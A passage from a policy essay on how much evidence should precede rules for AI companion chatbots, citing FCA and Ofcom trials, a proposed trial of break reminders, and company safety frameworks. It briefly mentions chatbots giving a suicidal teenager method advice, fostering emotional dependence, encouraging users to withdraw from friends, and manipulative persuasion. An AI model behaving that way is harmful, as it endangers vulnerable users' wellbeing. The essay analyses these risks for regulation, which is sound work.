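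**Limits for minors.** Children in the UK are more likely than adults to use AI chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts adult use at two thirds. Yet most trials exclude children, so lawmakers have had to guess which features harm them. McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that Britain is regulating companions as if the danger were romance, when teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant. AISI's trial gives this some support, because its friendly chatbot produced attachment in adults without being designed as a romantic partner. A ban on sexual role-play for children hardly needs a trial to justify it, but it will probably do little to reduce dependence on a general-purpose chatbot.

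### When deaths and lawsuits are enough

A lawsuit can reveal exactly what a chatbot wrote. If the records show it giving a suicidal teenager advice on methods, the company should fix that fault even if it happened only once. But the records can't show how many other users were harmed or helped, or whether a notice every three hours would have changed anything.

Waiting for a trial is also harder to justify when the harm is rare. Detecting even a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 risk takes a trial of tens of thousands of people, and suicide is rarer still. It would be unreasonable to demand such a trial before requiring a chatbot to offer a helpline number, which costs little and is unlikely to hurt anyone.

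Alerting parents is a less obvious choice. Some teenagers would get help sooner, but others might stop confiding in anyone once they learned that the chatbot reports them. A few deaths are a good reason to act quickly, but they give little guidance on which action to take when a remedy could plausibly backfire.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. They can ease the dilemma by adopting a rule provisionally and collecting the missing evidence while it is in force. Britain plans to do this more thoroughly for social media than for chatbots. The Wellcome Trust will fund independent studies of the ban on social media for under-16s, involving tens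 of thousands of teenagers, but the government's monitoring plan mentions chatbots only as a subject for surveys of attitudes.

### How British regulators test rules by experiment

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, has tested design features much like those that worry chatbot regulators. For *Digital engagement practices*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024) recruited people through Prolific to use an imitation share-trading app, and 9,140 completed the experiment. Each person started with 50p of real money and could trade for five minutes or earn more by copying out strings of letters and numbers. Every trade after the first allocation carried a 2% fee and prices moved unpredictably, so the best strategy was to stop trading.

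The researchers randomly assigned people to a plain trading app or a version with one of four added features. People using the plain app made 13.6 trades on average. Frequent pop-up notifications raised this by 11%, and points towards a £10 prize draw raised it by 12%. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of successful traders had no statistically significant effect. About 15% of people left before the end, with no detectable difference between groups.

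None of the features detectably changed what people earned from trading. But all four distracted people from the copying task, so they completed fewer strings than the control group and earned less from it. The loss was small, because each string was worth only 1p. Gathergood and colleagues concluded only that firms and regulators should keep scrutinising such features. A trial showing that a friendly greeting keeps people talking to a chatbot for longer would justify a similar response.

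An older FCA trial led directly to a rule. In 2014 the regulator tested four kinds of disclosure on more than 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers. Printing last year's price on the renewal notice worked best. The FCA reported that it led 11% to 18% more people to switch or negotiate when prices rose sharply. Insurers have had to print the old price on renewals since 1 April 2017 (CMS Law-Now, *Increased transparency and engagement at renewal in general insurance markets*, 2016).

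The rule's effects differed from the trial's. Frontier Economics' *Notice the difference* reports that the trial had found its largest effect on switching in home insurance and none in motor insurance, and calls this almost the opposite of what the rule achieved. The FCA argued that insurers had lowered renewal prices in response to the rule, which may explain the difference. A trial with three firms could hardly have predicted that response. Chatbot companies could react too, for instance by following a compulsory break with a message that tempts the user back. A regulator should therefore measure the effects again after a rule comes into force.

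### Ofcom's trial of safety settings

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, ran a trial with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17. Participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed and were invited to review their safety settings (Ofcom, *Protective defaults for social media platforms*, 2026). The settings covered location sharing, suggested connections and direct messages, and all started at the most protective level.

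Ofcom randomly assigned people to four versions of the settings page. One had no extra text, one explained the risks of switching a setting off, one showed a warning after a change, and one asked people to confirm their changes. About three quarters of participants opened the page, and 92% of those left everything on. The explanations and warnings made no detectable difference. Only about 6% of all participants switched anything off, so a warning could prevent few changes. With about 1,430 children in each group, the trial could easily have missed the effect of a warning that cut the share of children switching something off from 6% to 4%.

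The government used the trial to support overnight curfews that are on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can switch them off. It reported that 95% of participants had kept their settings, which evidently includes the quarter who never opened the page. More seriously, every group had the protective settings on from the start, so the trial cannot show how much the default itself mattered. An earlier Ofcom trial with 3,500 adults did compare defaults. It found that 15% chose to reduce sensitive content when the feed showed all content by default, while 42% kept the reduced setting when that was the default.

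Ofcom also warns that people using an imitation platform have no friends there to impress or messages to miss. A teenager who leaves a curfew on during a five-minute test might switch it off the first night their friends are talking without them. Even so, a government that can cite a randomised trial of a social media curfew could reasonably be expected to run a trial of chatbot breaks.

### A trial of the reminder

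Researchers could test reminders without a company's help. With participants' permission, a program on their phones could time their use of a companion app and show the reminder over it. New York would be a poor location, because its law entitles every user to reminders and a control group would have to go without them. Britain has no such rule for adults, so AISI could run the trial there.

It would recruit adults who already use a companion app for at least an hour a day and randomly assign them to four arms:

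- **Control.** The program records use but displays nothing.
- **New York's rule.** A notice that the companion is a machine appears at the start of the day's first conversation and after every three hours of continuous use.
- **Frequent notice.** The same notice appears every 30 minutes.
- **Break prompt.** Every 30 minutes, the program suggests a break without mentioning that the companion is a machine.

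The notices would run for 12 weeks, with a final survey three months after they stop. The main outcome would be a score for emotional dependence. Researchers would also record loneliness, contact with other people, any distress just after a notice, and time spent on the app, especially at night. The program should count how often each notice appears, because if hardly anyone in the second arm reaches three hours, New York's rule amounts to little more than one notice at the start of each day's use.

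By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between an arm and the control takes about 800 people per arm if first and last scores correlate at 0.7. Comparing three arms with the control raises the chance of a false alarm, and a correction like the one the FCA used in its trading trial increases the number to about 1,070 per arm. If a fifth of people drop out, AISI would need to recruit about 5,350 across the four groups. Paying them an assumed £40 each to complete the surveys would cost about £214,000.

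AISI should agree with the relevant department beforehand which results would change the rule. If the 95% interval for the effect of New York's notice on dependence falls entirely within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, the government should stop presenting the notice as protection against dependence, though it might keep a single notice for honesty's sake. If the frequent notice reduces dependence by at least 0.1 standard deviations without increasing loneliness or distress, three hours is too long between notices. If the break prompt does equally well, the interruption helps people more than the information does.

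### From an average effect to a rule

An average effect does not by itself tell a government what to do. Suppose the trial finds that break prompts reduce dependence by 0.1 standard deviations, in an invented country where a million adults use companion chatbots. If scores follow a bell curve and the worst 10% count as serious dependence, moving everyone down by 0.1 cuts that share to about 8.4%. The government still has to work out how many people see the prompts, how long the effect lasts, and who loses out:

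| Step | Assumption | Result in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10% of users talk for long enough to see the prompts | 100,000 people |
| Average effect | Serious dependence falls from 10% to 8.4% | 1,600 fewer cases |
| Persistence | Half the effect disappears as people learn to ignore the prompts | 800 fewer cases |
| Unequal harm | 5,000 of these people are very isolated, and the prompts seriously distress 4% of them | 200 people worse off |
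| Lost benefits | Some people give up a chatbot that was helping them | 100 people worse off |

If all these outcomes matter equally, the rule helps 500 more people than it harms. If the government considers each of the 300 harms three times as bad as a case of dependence, the rule does more harm than good. Officials cannot settle that judgement with the trial's results, but they should state it openly.

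The estimate of 200 distressed people would also be the hardest to check. If 5% of participants were very isolated, each arm would have about 53 such people, and at a 4% rate, two of them would be seriously distressed. To check the estimate, researchers would have to recruit many more isolated people than a typical sample contains.

The government risks making a mistake if it has to decide before it has the trial's results. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the prompts work as assumed, and that otherwise they only cause the 300 harms. Adopting the rule then has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 300 = 100 people a year, and the rule is worth adopting as long as the chance that it works is above 37.5%. If a trial could show whether the rule works, the government would adopt it only if it did, for an expected benefit of 0.5 × 500 = 250 people a year.

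On these assumptions, the best choice is to adopt the prompts now and run the trial at the same time, which requires a legal exemption for the control group. The extra 150 people a year benefit only if the government would repeal a rule that failed. An expiry date would help, because ministers would have to present evidence to keep the rule. The case for waiting is stronger for a measure that is hard to reverse, such as closing a service that people have relied on for years.

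### Company thresholds for persuasion

Companies also decide how much evidence of harm should delay a product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyber-attacks. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical and would not release one that still scored above medium after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked risks and said it would address it through its rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

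The trials offer some support for that decision. The framework is meant for catastrophes, and a shift of 9 points that mostly fades within a month is hard to class with a biological weapon. But the change also removed a check that OpenAI had been required to make. AISI's largest trial found that one version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than an earlier one. Under the revised framework, no increase of that kind, however large, would by itself block a release.

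Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its exploratory threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The definition sets no minimum for the size of the change or the number of people affected, so an outsider couldn't tell from the results of a persuasion trial whether a model had crossed the threshold.

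Neither policy's threshold fits a chatbot that slowly makes some of its users dependent. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests examine the model's replies, so they can detect a chatbot that encourages someone to withdraw from friends. A trial to find out whether users do withdraw would take months, and by then the model would already be on sale.
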